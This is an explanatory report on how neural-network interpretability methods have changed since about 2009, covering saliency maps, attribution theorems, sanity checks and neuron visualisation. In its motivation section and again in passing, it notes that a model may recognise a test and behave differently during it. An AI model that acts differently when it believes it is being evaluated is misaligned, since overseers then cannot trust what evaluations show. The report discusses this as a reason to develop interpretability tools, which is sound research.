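# How often interpretability methods for neural networks have changed, why, and what that implies for forecasts

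## What interpretability methods examine and what counts as a new one

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network in terms people can follow. It is needed because engineers write only the training procedure, which then sets the numbers that determine what the network does. Alan Turing foresaw the result in 1950, when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" (quoted in Bau, 2024, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*).

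Researchers have changed their preferred interpretability tools several times since about 2009. Whether those changes can support a forecast depends on what counts as a change, which in turn depends on what the tools do and which parts of a network they examine.

### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, drew a network that computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has one "hidden" neuron between the inputs and the output neuron.

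Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing along it. Each input connects to both the hidden neuron and the output neuron with weight +1. The hidden neuron connects to the output neuron with weight −2. Each neuron adds up what arrives and produces 1 if the sum exceeds its threshold (1.5 for the hidden neuron, 0.5 for the output neuron) and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | Sum at hidden neuron | Hidden neuron produces | Sum at output neuron | Output |
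|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. Activations change with the input, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends. Neurons at the same stage of the calculation form a layer. The hidden layer here has only one neuron. The third column shows that it detects when both inputs are on, and the weight of −2 then cancels the output.

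A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes very slightly. Training uses the gradient of the error with respect to each weight. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Rumelhart and colleagues replaced the hard threshold with a smooth curve to make this possible, because a threshold has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. Interpretability researchers often use a different gradient, that of the output with respect to the input, to see which parts of the input matter.

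The small network, with only five weights, already shows why this takes care. When both inputs are 1, lowering the first to 0.9 leaves the hidden neuron on and reduces the sum at the output neuron from 0 to −0.1. By this measure, the first input pushes the output up. Setting the first input to 0 instead turns the hidden neuron off, which raises the sum to 1 and turns the output on. By this measure, the first input was holding the output down. Both calculations are correct, but they give opposite signs for the input's effect because the first measures a small change and the second measures removal.

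### The parts of a transformer

Today's language models combine the same ingredients in a larger arrangement called the transformer, which dates from 2017. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a series of additions to a running list of numbers.

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, its embedding. From then on every token position has its own list, the residual stream, and each layer of the model adds something to it in two steps:

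x′ = x + attention(x and the earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step carries information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a weight for every position up to and including the current one, takes a weighted mix of information from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. For example, to prefer "has" over "have" after "A report about the Impressionists", a model needs information from "report" rather than from the nearer plural, "Impressionists". Only attention heads can bring that information forward to the position where the model predicts the verb.

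The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also called the feedforward layer) works on one position at a time and resembles the small network above. It computes MLP(x) = g(x·W_in)·W_out, where W_in and W_out are tables of weights and g is a function applied to each number separately. The outputs of g are the activations of the layer's neurons. A column of W_in holds the pattern that makes one neuron active, and the matching row of W_out holds what that neuron adds to the residual stream. After the last layer, a final table of weights turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are converted into probabilities for the next token. Because each part adds its output to the residual stream, one can split a score into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLP layers, leaving aside a rescaling step.

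Because g treats each neuron separately, there is some reason to consider single neurons natural units. There is much less reason to consider a single number in the residual stream one, because one could rotate the whole list of numbers, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and leave the output unchanged. Many researchers therefore study directions, which are weighted combinations of activations, such as 0.8 times one plus 0.3 times another. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that the coefficients in these combinations are not part of the model. Researchers have to find them, usually by training a second, smaller model.

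### Why researchers have to choose a method

Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, define an interpretability method as any process that describes a system's computations in human terms. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want to use such methods to monitor models for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit their behaviour, predict what they will do in new situations and extract knowledge that people do not yet have. Behavioural tests alone are not enough for this, because two models can give identical answers through different computations, and one of them may be using a shortcut that fails outside the test. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

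A neural network contains too much for inspection alone to settle the matter. Twelve neurons form 4,096 possible groups, each additional neuron doubles that number, and there are infinitely many directions in activation space. Any method therefore has to restrict its search in advance, and the restriction shapes what it can find.

Even an exhaustive search of a network may find more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or function, then enumerated the explanations. They found 85 circuits (sets of connected neurons) that each computed the function perfectly on their own. The neurons in a circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving some 45,500 explanations altogether. They also worked in the opposite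 direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

Exclusive or has only four input cases, so there is little evidence for ruling out explanations. Networks that Méloux and colleagues trained on several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for each gate, though the decline stopped at about four gates. Real language models can also have more than one explanation for the same behavior. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) overwrote groups of 12 neurons in three small models to change their answers to two-step questions, then tried every subset of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting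 the whole group changed the preferred answer, the group contained two subsets with no neuron in common that were each enough to change it.

How much the choice between explanations matters depends on their use. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that differently built circuits in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters did the same job, so the choice between them may be harmless. Any explanation that works is enough for someone who only wants to steer a model. The choice matters more when the goal is to learn whether a model believes it is being tested, because explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge without limit on new data, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues.

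### Three questions that separate method families

Researchers have no agreed way to classify interpretability methods. Räuker and colleagues sort them by the part of the network under study and by whether they act during or after training. Mueller and colleagues sort them by the unit of analysis and the way of searching for it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) tags each paper with an object, a way of locating it and a way of changing it. *Mechanist* (2026), a system for automating interpretability research, has a library of 32 methods in eleven families. Anyone counting new methods therefore has to decide first how different two methods must be to count separately.

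One usable rule is to group techniques into a method family if they study the same kind of object, do the same thing to it, and share a standard of success. Two different families can study the same object, such as the hidden neuron in the exclusive-or network. One researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from the neuron's activation whether both inputs are on, and succeeds if the probe is accurate on fresh examples. Another sets the activation to 0 and succeeds if the output changes as predicted. In this network it does, because the output for two active inputs becomes 1, which means the network now computes plain "or".

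The definition of an interpretability method should include its test of success, because the test limits what a result can show. For example, an accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists confusing the two among the field's recurring errors.

A variant improves a family without changing its object, operation or test. For example, plain gradient scores measure the effect of a small change to the input at a single point, whereas the variant called integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral input to the real one. It still gives each part of the input a score, and researchers judge these scores the same way as other such scores.

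An import is a method that is new to neural network interpretability but already established elsewhere. In 1991 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to follow a network's hidden activations as it processed a sentence word by word. Statisticians had known the technique since 1901. An import can still start a new method family, because the rule above concerns only what interpretability researchers were doing before.

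A turnover occurs when one family of methods replaces another as the field's main tool. According to Barez and colleagues, probes were popular in language research between 2016 and 2019. From 2020 many researchers moved to interventions, partly because probing studies had seldom checked whether the model used the information the probe found. Researchers still use probes, so a turnover can occur without the older tool being abandoned.

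### Work before 2009

Mueller and colleagues say the first mechanistic interpretability study was arguably *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which popularized the modern way of training neural networks. The researchers trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. The researchers then examined the weights connecting the inputs for the 24 people to six neurons in the first hidden layer. One neuron distinguished English from Italian people, another tracked their generation, and a third tracked their branch of the family. The input didn't label any of these features. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers shrank every weight by 0.2% after each training step, so that only useful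 ones stayed large.

Researchers could read the weights of small networks by eye, but each reading applied to only one task. Baron's *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* gives this as the reason researchers turned to more general forms such as rules. Rule extraction became a field of its own in the 1990s, large enough for Andrews, Diederich and Tickle to survey in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN program, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), ran a trained network on many inputs and built a decision tree, a chain of simple yes-or-no tests, that gave nearly the same answers. Thrun's method, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, instead analysed the network itself, checking if-then rules by working out which ranges of activation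 were compatible with one another. The field already graded its methods by criteria similar to modern ones. The overview *Understanding the data* lists the type of rule, its fidelity to the network, its comprehensibility, and whether the method analyses individual neurons.

Sensitivity analysis, also in use by the 1990s, involved changing one input at a time and measuring how much the output changed. It was a forerunner of today's input scores. Rule extraction became less useful as networks grew, because it produced too many rules for anyone to read. According to Mueller and colleagues, researchers turned to visualisation in the 2000s.

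### The method families since 2009

The lines of work that followed overlap in time. The years mark early influential work, not the first appearance of an idea.

| Method family | From about | Object | Operation | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps and other input scores | 2014 | Parts of the input | Score each part by gradient or removal | Removing high-scoring parts changes the output |
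| Single neurons and pictures of what excites them | 2009 | One neuron | Find or create the inputs that activate it most | People can name what it responds to |
| Probes and concept directions | 2015 | Activations of a layer | Train a classifier for a chosen property | Accuracy on fresh examples |
| Causal interventions and circuits | 2017–2020 | Components and their connections | Switch off or overwrite activations | The output changes as predicted |
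| Sparse dictionaries of features | 2023 | Activations of a layer | Rewrite them as a sum of a few learned entries | Close reconstruction from entries people can name |
| Decomposed computations | 2024 | What a layer does, or its weights | Build a sparse stand-in, or split the weights into parts | The same output with few active parts |
| Lenses and text decoders | 2020 | An activation in a language model | Turn it into ranked words or sentences | The words match the model's known content or later behaviour |
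| Single neurons in large language models | 2026 | Neurons in MLP layers | Trace, label and remove small groups | The output changes, and removing random neurons has little effect |

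## Saliency maps and other scores for inputs

A saliency map ranks the parts of one input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, by how much each mattered to one output, without showing what happens inside the network. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, traces the demand for such rankings to AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012. AlexNet's computation was too long to follow, and its inputs were single pixels, which mean little on their own.

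Zeiler and Fergus hid parts of the picture by moving a small grey square across it, and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" depended mainly on the dog's face. This method is slower than using gradients because it takes hundreds of runs of the network for each picture, and the size and colour of the square are arbitrary.

### From class score to picture

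Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described what became the standard gradient map, and credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010. Their network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Making a map takes four steps:

1. Feed in the photograph and compute a score for every class.
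2. Pick a class, usually the one with the highest score, and take its score before the network converts scores into probabilities. (A probability can also rise because the other classes' scores fall.)
3. Work backwards through the network, as in training, but keep the weights fixed and continue all the way to the input. This gives the derivative of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue value of each pixel.
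4. Drop the minus signs, keep the largest of the three numbers for each pixel, and display it as brightness.

For images close to the original photograph, the class score is roughly a weighted sum of pixel values, with the derivatives as the weights. A bright pixel in the map therefore marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on image labels, not on object positions.

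### Five more ways to assign credit

A gradient can miss an input's effect once the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-input network that computes f(x) = min(x, 1). The output rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

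Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x, and multiplies the result by the distance:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i] dα

Here i stands for one part of the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the line passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. They note that economists had used the same formula since 1974 to divide the cost of a project among its participants, so integrated gradients is an import from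 economics.

Layerwise relevance propagation also divides up the output, but does so one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to show a human expert which pixels speak for a classification and which speak against it. The whole output starts as the "relevance" of the final neuron. Each neuron k then passes its relevance R_k back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

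share of neuron i = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

where a_i is the activation of neuron i, w_ik is the weight from i to k, and the sum covers all neurons feeding k. If a neuron with relevance 10 received contributions of 3, 3 and −1, it passes back 6, 6 and −2, and the total is still 10. The rule breaks down when contributions cancel to zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applied the technique to images of tissue, therefore added a constant to the denominator to keep it away from zero.

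Grad-CAM has a different purpose, which is to tell classes apart. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, pixel-level maps for "cat" and for "dog" can look almost the same. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation from the pixels to the last convolutional layer, where each filter k produces a coarse map A^k of where it responded. They average the gradient of the class score over all positions in A^k to get one weight α_k for each filter, and then compute

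map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is a blurry patch, on a grid of 14 by 14 in the networks they used, that covers the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog". To recover detail they multiplied it by a map from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the network's weights. They cut an image into patches, greyed out random groups of them, and recorded the network's prediction for each altered copy. They then fitted a weighted sum of a few patches to these predictions, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and used the weights in this sum as the explanation. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

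Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This is a good result for the method, although the classifier's flaw was its reliance on a visible region of the picture.

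SHAP takes its rule from game theory. Features join a prediction one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's score is the average change in output when it joins. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where n is the number of features, S runs over all groups that leave out feature i, and f(S) is the average prediction when only the features in S are known. They proved that this is the only way of adding up feature effects that meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the output (counted from a base value), an absent feature must get 0, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes so as to rely on it at least as much in every combination. Twenty features already form more than a million groups, so in practice programs sample some of them.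 Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure, with a different weighting of the altered copies, gives SHAP scores.

Two sensible rules for dividing credit among inputs can still disagree. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3, integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The game-theoretic rule averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from 0 to their actual values. Whichever is changed second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

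For all their differences, the six techniques count as variants within one method family.

### Scrambled networks and random labels

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a network used, so a saliency map can't be checked against a correct answer. Many researchers instead judged maps by whether they looked sensible. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be misleading. Some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and does not use the network at all.

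"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced two checks. In the first, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. This took 17 stages in Inception v3, a large image classifier. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained. In the second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what a shirt or the digit 0 looks like in general, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

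| Method | Map after scrambling the weights | Map after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, breaks into pieces |
| Guided Backprop | Stays the same | Changes somewhat, still covers most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |

Guided Grad-CAM, the detailed version of Grad-CAM, failed along with Guided Backprop. Bau's overview presents the finding as true of gradient-based maps in general, but the plain gradient passed.

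Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because its formula multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, that difference is the picture itself, so the outline of a bird remains visible even if the gradients are noise. For Guided Backprop, Adebayo and colleagues point to the architecture. They showed that even a single layer of random convolutional filters produces gradients that stand out at edges.

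Defenders objected first to how the maps were compared. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled every map to the same range before displaying it. This discards the total of the scores, which for integrated gradients equals the change in output from the baseline. *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly's reply to an early version of the work, printed that total under each map as the scrambling proceeded. The choice of statistic also matters. When Adebayo and colleagues ranked pixels by absolute score, the maps from integrated gradients stayed similar to the originals. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers. A person looking at the maps might miss this difference, which a program reading the scores would detect.

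The second objection is that maps of trained and random networks may look alike because of the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a good map of a trained network may highlight it, and so may a map of a random one. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only one of several objects. In one, they added a shape to some of the digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. A later review, *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), concludes that a failed check applies to a combination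 of method, network and task, and does not prove that the method ignores the weights in general.

This reply rebuts the broad claim that Guided Backprop ignores the network. It is less useful to someone debugging an ordinary photo classifier, because the original failure still holds there. Passing the test also doesn't prove much, since a method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass too. Controls with random networks nevertheless became common and have since exposed problems in several other families of methods.

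### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and see whether the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall whichever pixels are deleted, because the altered pictures are unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained from scratch on such pictures reached 63.53%.

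The remove-and-retrain test deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, then trains new networks on the altered images. If the ranking is good, deleting those pixels should make the new networks much less accurate. For each method, the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels were deleted from every training and test image in three large collections, and five networks were trained on each version. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than a random ranking. Averaging the maps of 15 noisy copies of the image (SmoothGrad) did not help. Squaring the scores before averaging, or taking their variance instead, beat random rankings by a wide margin.

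The plain gradient thus passed the sanity checks but failed this test. Grad-CAM did better in two later studies of small images, *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021). Both found that it picked out important pixels, while integrated gradients did poorly. In the 2021 study, removing up to 70% of the pixels chosen by integrated gradients did not reduce the retrained network's accuracy.

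The test may also measure things it shouldn't. The retrained network differs from the one the map explains, and it can learn to use information that the first network ignored. It can guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but deleting a solid patch can remove a whole object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects. The 2021 study found that smoothing alone raised one method's result to the level of Grad-CAM, so part of Grad-CAM's success may come from the blurriness of its maps.

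### What a score cannot settle

People often read scores as predictions about change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took scores close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. In Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, the central theorem concerns exactly this kind of inference. It asks whether a score reveals how the output would respond if one feature moved within a given range around its present value. The theorem has four assumptions:

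- The method is complete, as defined above, and linear. Linear means that if a model is just a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a wide choice of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models do not.
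- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range.
- The user sees only the scores and wants a guarantee that holds for every model in the set.

Under these assumptions, the user cannot be sure of doing better than chance. Suppose the user wants to tell whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature increases. The guaranteed success rate for models whose output rises and the guaranteed rate for models whose output falls can add up to at most 100%, and a coin flip already achieves 50% on each.

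A feature can get the same score in two models whose outputs move in opposite directions when the feature increases slightly. Suppose a model has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and a present value of 1. Completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between. The function f(x) = x gets a score of 1 and is rising at x = 1, while a function that climbs from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then drops to 1 gets the same score but is falling there. A score of zero also doesn't mean that an input has no effect. When both inputs of the exclusive-or network are on, SHAP with a baseline of 0 gives each of them 0, because each raises the output by 1 if it joins first and lowers it by 1 if it joins second, but switching off either one changes the output from 0 to 1.

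The theorem covers the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the methods do better on networks trained on real data. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to chance. The plain gradient is provably reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input.

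They recommend instead changing the feature many times and watching the output. For ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitivity of a given size more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change faster than the input. The theorem does not apply to the original purpose of completeness, which is to divide the difference between an output and a baseline output among the features, but few users look at a heatmap for that purpose.

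*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. If income and spending carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies on income and the next an equally good model that relies on spending. A faithful ranking then changes between runs, a stable one misdescribes at least one of the models, and one that ties the two features is incomplete.

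### Where input scores are still used

The methods remained in use despite the sanity checks, the retraining test and Bilodeau's theorems. In September 2024, Bau still described Grad-CAM as widely used in practice. Captum, a free software library from Facebook, offered all the main methods, and another library, Inseq, adapted them to language models. SHAP and integrated gradients had spread to medicine and chemistry, for tasks such as intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and the study of how molecules bind.

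The evidence for 2025 and 2026 is more indirect. *The Attribution Impossibility*, which appeared in May 2026, covers feature rankings for decision-tree ensembles and other common models of tabular data, and includes advice on deployment. This suggests that people still use such rankings, though it doesn't show how many. Gradients are also now used in other tools, including some of the 2026 lenses that turn a language model's activations into words.

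Input scores lost their standing among researchers who want to know what a network represents, and better maps would not have changed that. A perfect score might show that the phrase "this is only an exercise" had a large effect on a language model's answer. It would not show whether the phrase led the model to represent the situation as a test, because that representation, if it exists, is in the activations and not in the prompt.

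## Single neurons and pictures of what excites them

Input scores explain one output for one input. Researchers use another family of methods, which began slightly earlier, to learn what a network represents in general by finding the inputs that make each neuron most active. Neuroscientists had long studied brains this way. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and reported in 1959 that many fired most strongly at a bar or edge of light at a particular angle. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, an essay on the field's history, describes collecting a neuron's most exciting inputs as basically their method, so this report counts it as an import.

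### Collecting inputs and creating them

The simplest procedure is to run a trained network on thousands of inputs, record one neuron's activation for each, and look at the inputs that activate it most. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) pointed out that this leaves unclear how many examples to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one excited the neuron.

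They therefore created an input from scratch, a technique they called activation maximisation. It looks for

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where h(x) is the activation of the chosen neuron, ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. The search has four steps:

1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to each pixel, as for a saliency map.
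3. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the image so that ‖x‖ equals the average for the training images, and repeat until the activation stops rising.

Without a limit on size the search would never end. A neuron that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ becomes more active whenever both inputs grow. With ‖x‖ = 1, the best input is (0.6, 0.8), which has the same proportions as the weights. Later versions replace the fixed size with a penalty R(x), called a regulariser:

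x* = arg max [h(x) − R(x)]

Simonyan and colleagues used R(x) = λ‖x‖² to create pictures for the output neurons of their ImageNet classifier. In the small example, λ = 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits or on patches of photographs 12 pixels wide. They started the search from nine random images for each neuron, and most starts led to roughly the same picture. Each neuron seemed to respond most strongly to one pattern, which a single picture could show, but this did not hold for larger networks.

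### Better pictures

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus still used real images but tried to find which part of each image excited a neuron. For each filter, which counts as one neuron here, they took the nine strongest activations in a set of photographs. For each one, they set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, down to the pixels, to show the structure in the photograph that excited the neuron. In one case, the nine photographs seemed to have little in common, but the method showed that the neuron was responding to grass in the background.

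The pictures showed corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. Zeiler and Fergus also used them to improve the contest-winning AlexNet. They saw that its first layer covered mostly very fine and very coarse patterns and that its second layer contained artefacts. They made the first layer's filters smaller and moved them across the image in shorter steps, which improved accuracy.

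Activation maximisation needed more help on large networks. With no constraint, it produces noise that excites the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in the world. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, sorts the remedies into three families:

- **Penalties on fine detail** blur the image or punish differences between neighbouring pixels. They also suppress real edges.
- **Random shifts, rotations and rescaling** before each step leave only patterns that excite the neuron despite these changes.
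- **Learned models of real images** give the most lifelike pictures, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the added model.

*Feature Visualization* argues that created pictures can separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs, but it also shows that a single picture can mislead. One picture for a neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, suggested that the neuron responded to the top of a dog's head. When the researchers optimised several pictures at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded to fur texture instead. The photographs that excited the neuron broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon similar to fur in colour and texture.

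*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such pictures help people predict a neuron's behaviour. Participants saw either created pictures or real photographs that strongly excite a neuron, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time with created pictures and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Using photographs is the older method and takes less computation, though the comparison may favour it because the new images were photographs too.

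### Matching neurons to labelled concepts

A person looking at pictures can find a story for almost any neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person with a measurement. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, mostly marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with every concept's labelled regions, using the "intersection over union":

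IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

with both counts summed over the whole collection. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. This is a low bar, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass it if they share only eight.

In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, human raters found 194 of 256 neurons interpretable. They accepted the automatic label for 71% of those, which is about 138 neurons, or a little over half the layer. A second group of raters accepted 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for interpretable neurons, partly because few of the available labels suited simple patterns.

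Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons match concepts better than random directions in the layer's activation space do. They rotated the layer's activations at random, which loses no information, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. This was good evidence for studying neurons, at least in image classifiers.

A label still doesn't show that the network uses the neuron for anything. Morcos and colleagues had argued in 2018 that neurons which respond selectively to one class matter little to a network's performance. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that such neurons are crucial for recognising particular classes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured the effect on VGG-16, a larger classifier of scenes, by setting neurons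 in its last convolutional layer to zero:

| Neurons removed, out of 512 | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

The four most important neurons detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing the top 20 lowered average accuracy across all 365 scene classes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. A neuron can therefore be important to one class even if removing it barely changes the average.

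The labels were less reliable. Some researchers had called a neuron an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that excited it most showed the same object. Such a neuron may still ignore most images of that object. Gale, Martin and colleagues (*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, 2020) measured how neurons in AlexNet responded to about 720,000 images, not just the top few. Even the most selective neurons failed to respond to many images of their object, responded to many images of other things, or both. Neurons that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors in two other networks had the same problems.

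Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, suspected that one-word labels were too simple. In the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier, the best single label for a neuron had an average IoU of only 0.059. They let a program combine up to ten labels with "and", "or" and "not", which raised the average to 0.099 but still left most of the mismatch unexplained. One supposed bullring detector responded to sports fields in general, except football fields.

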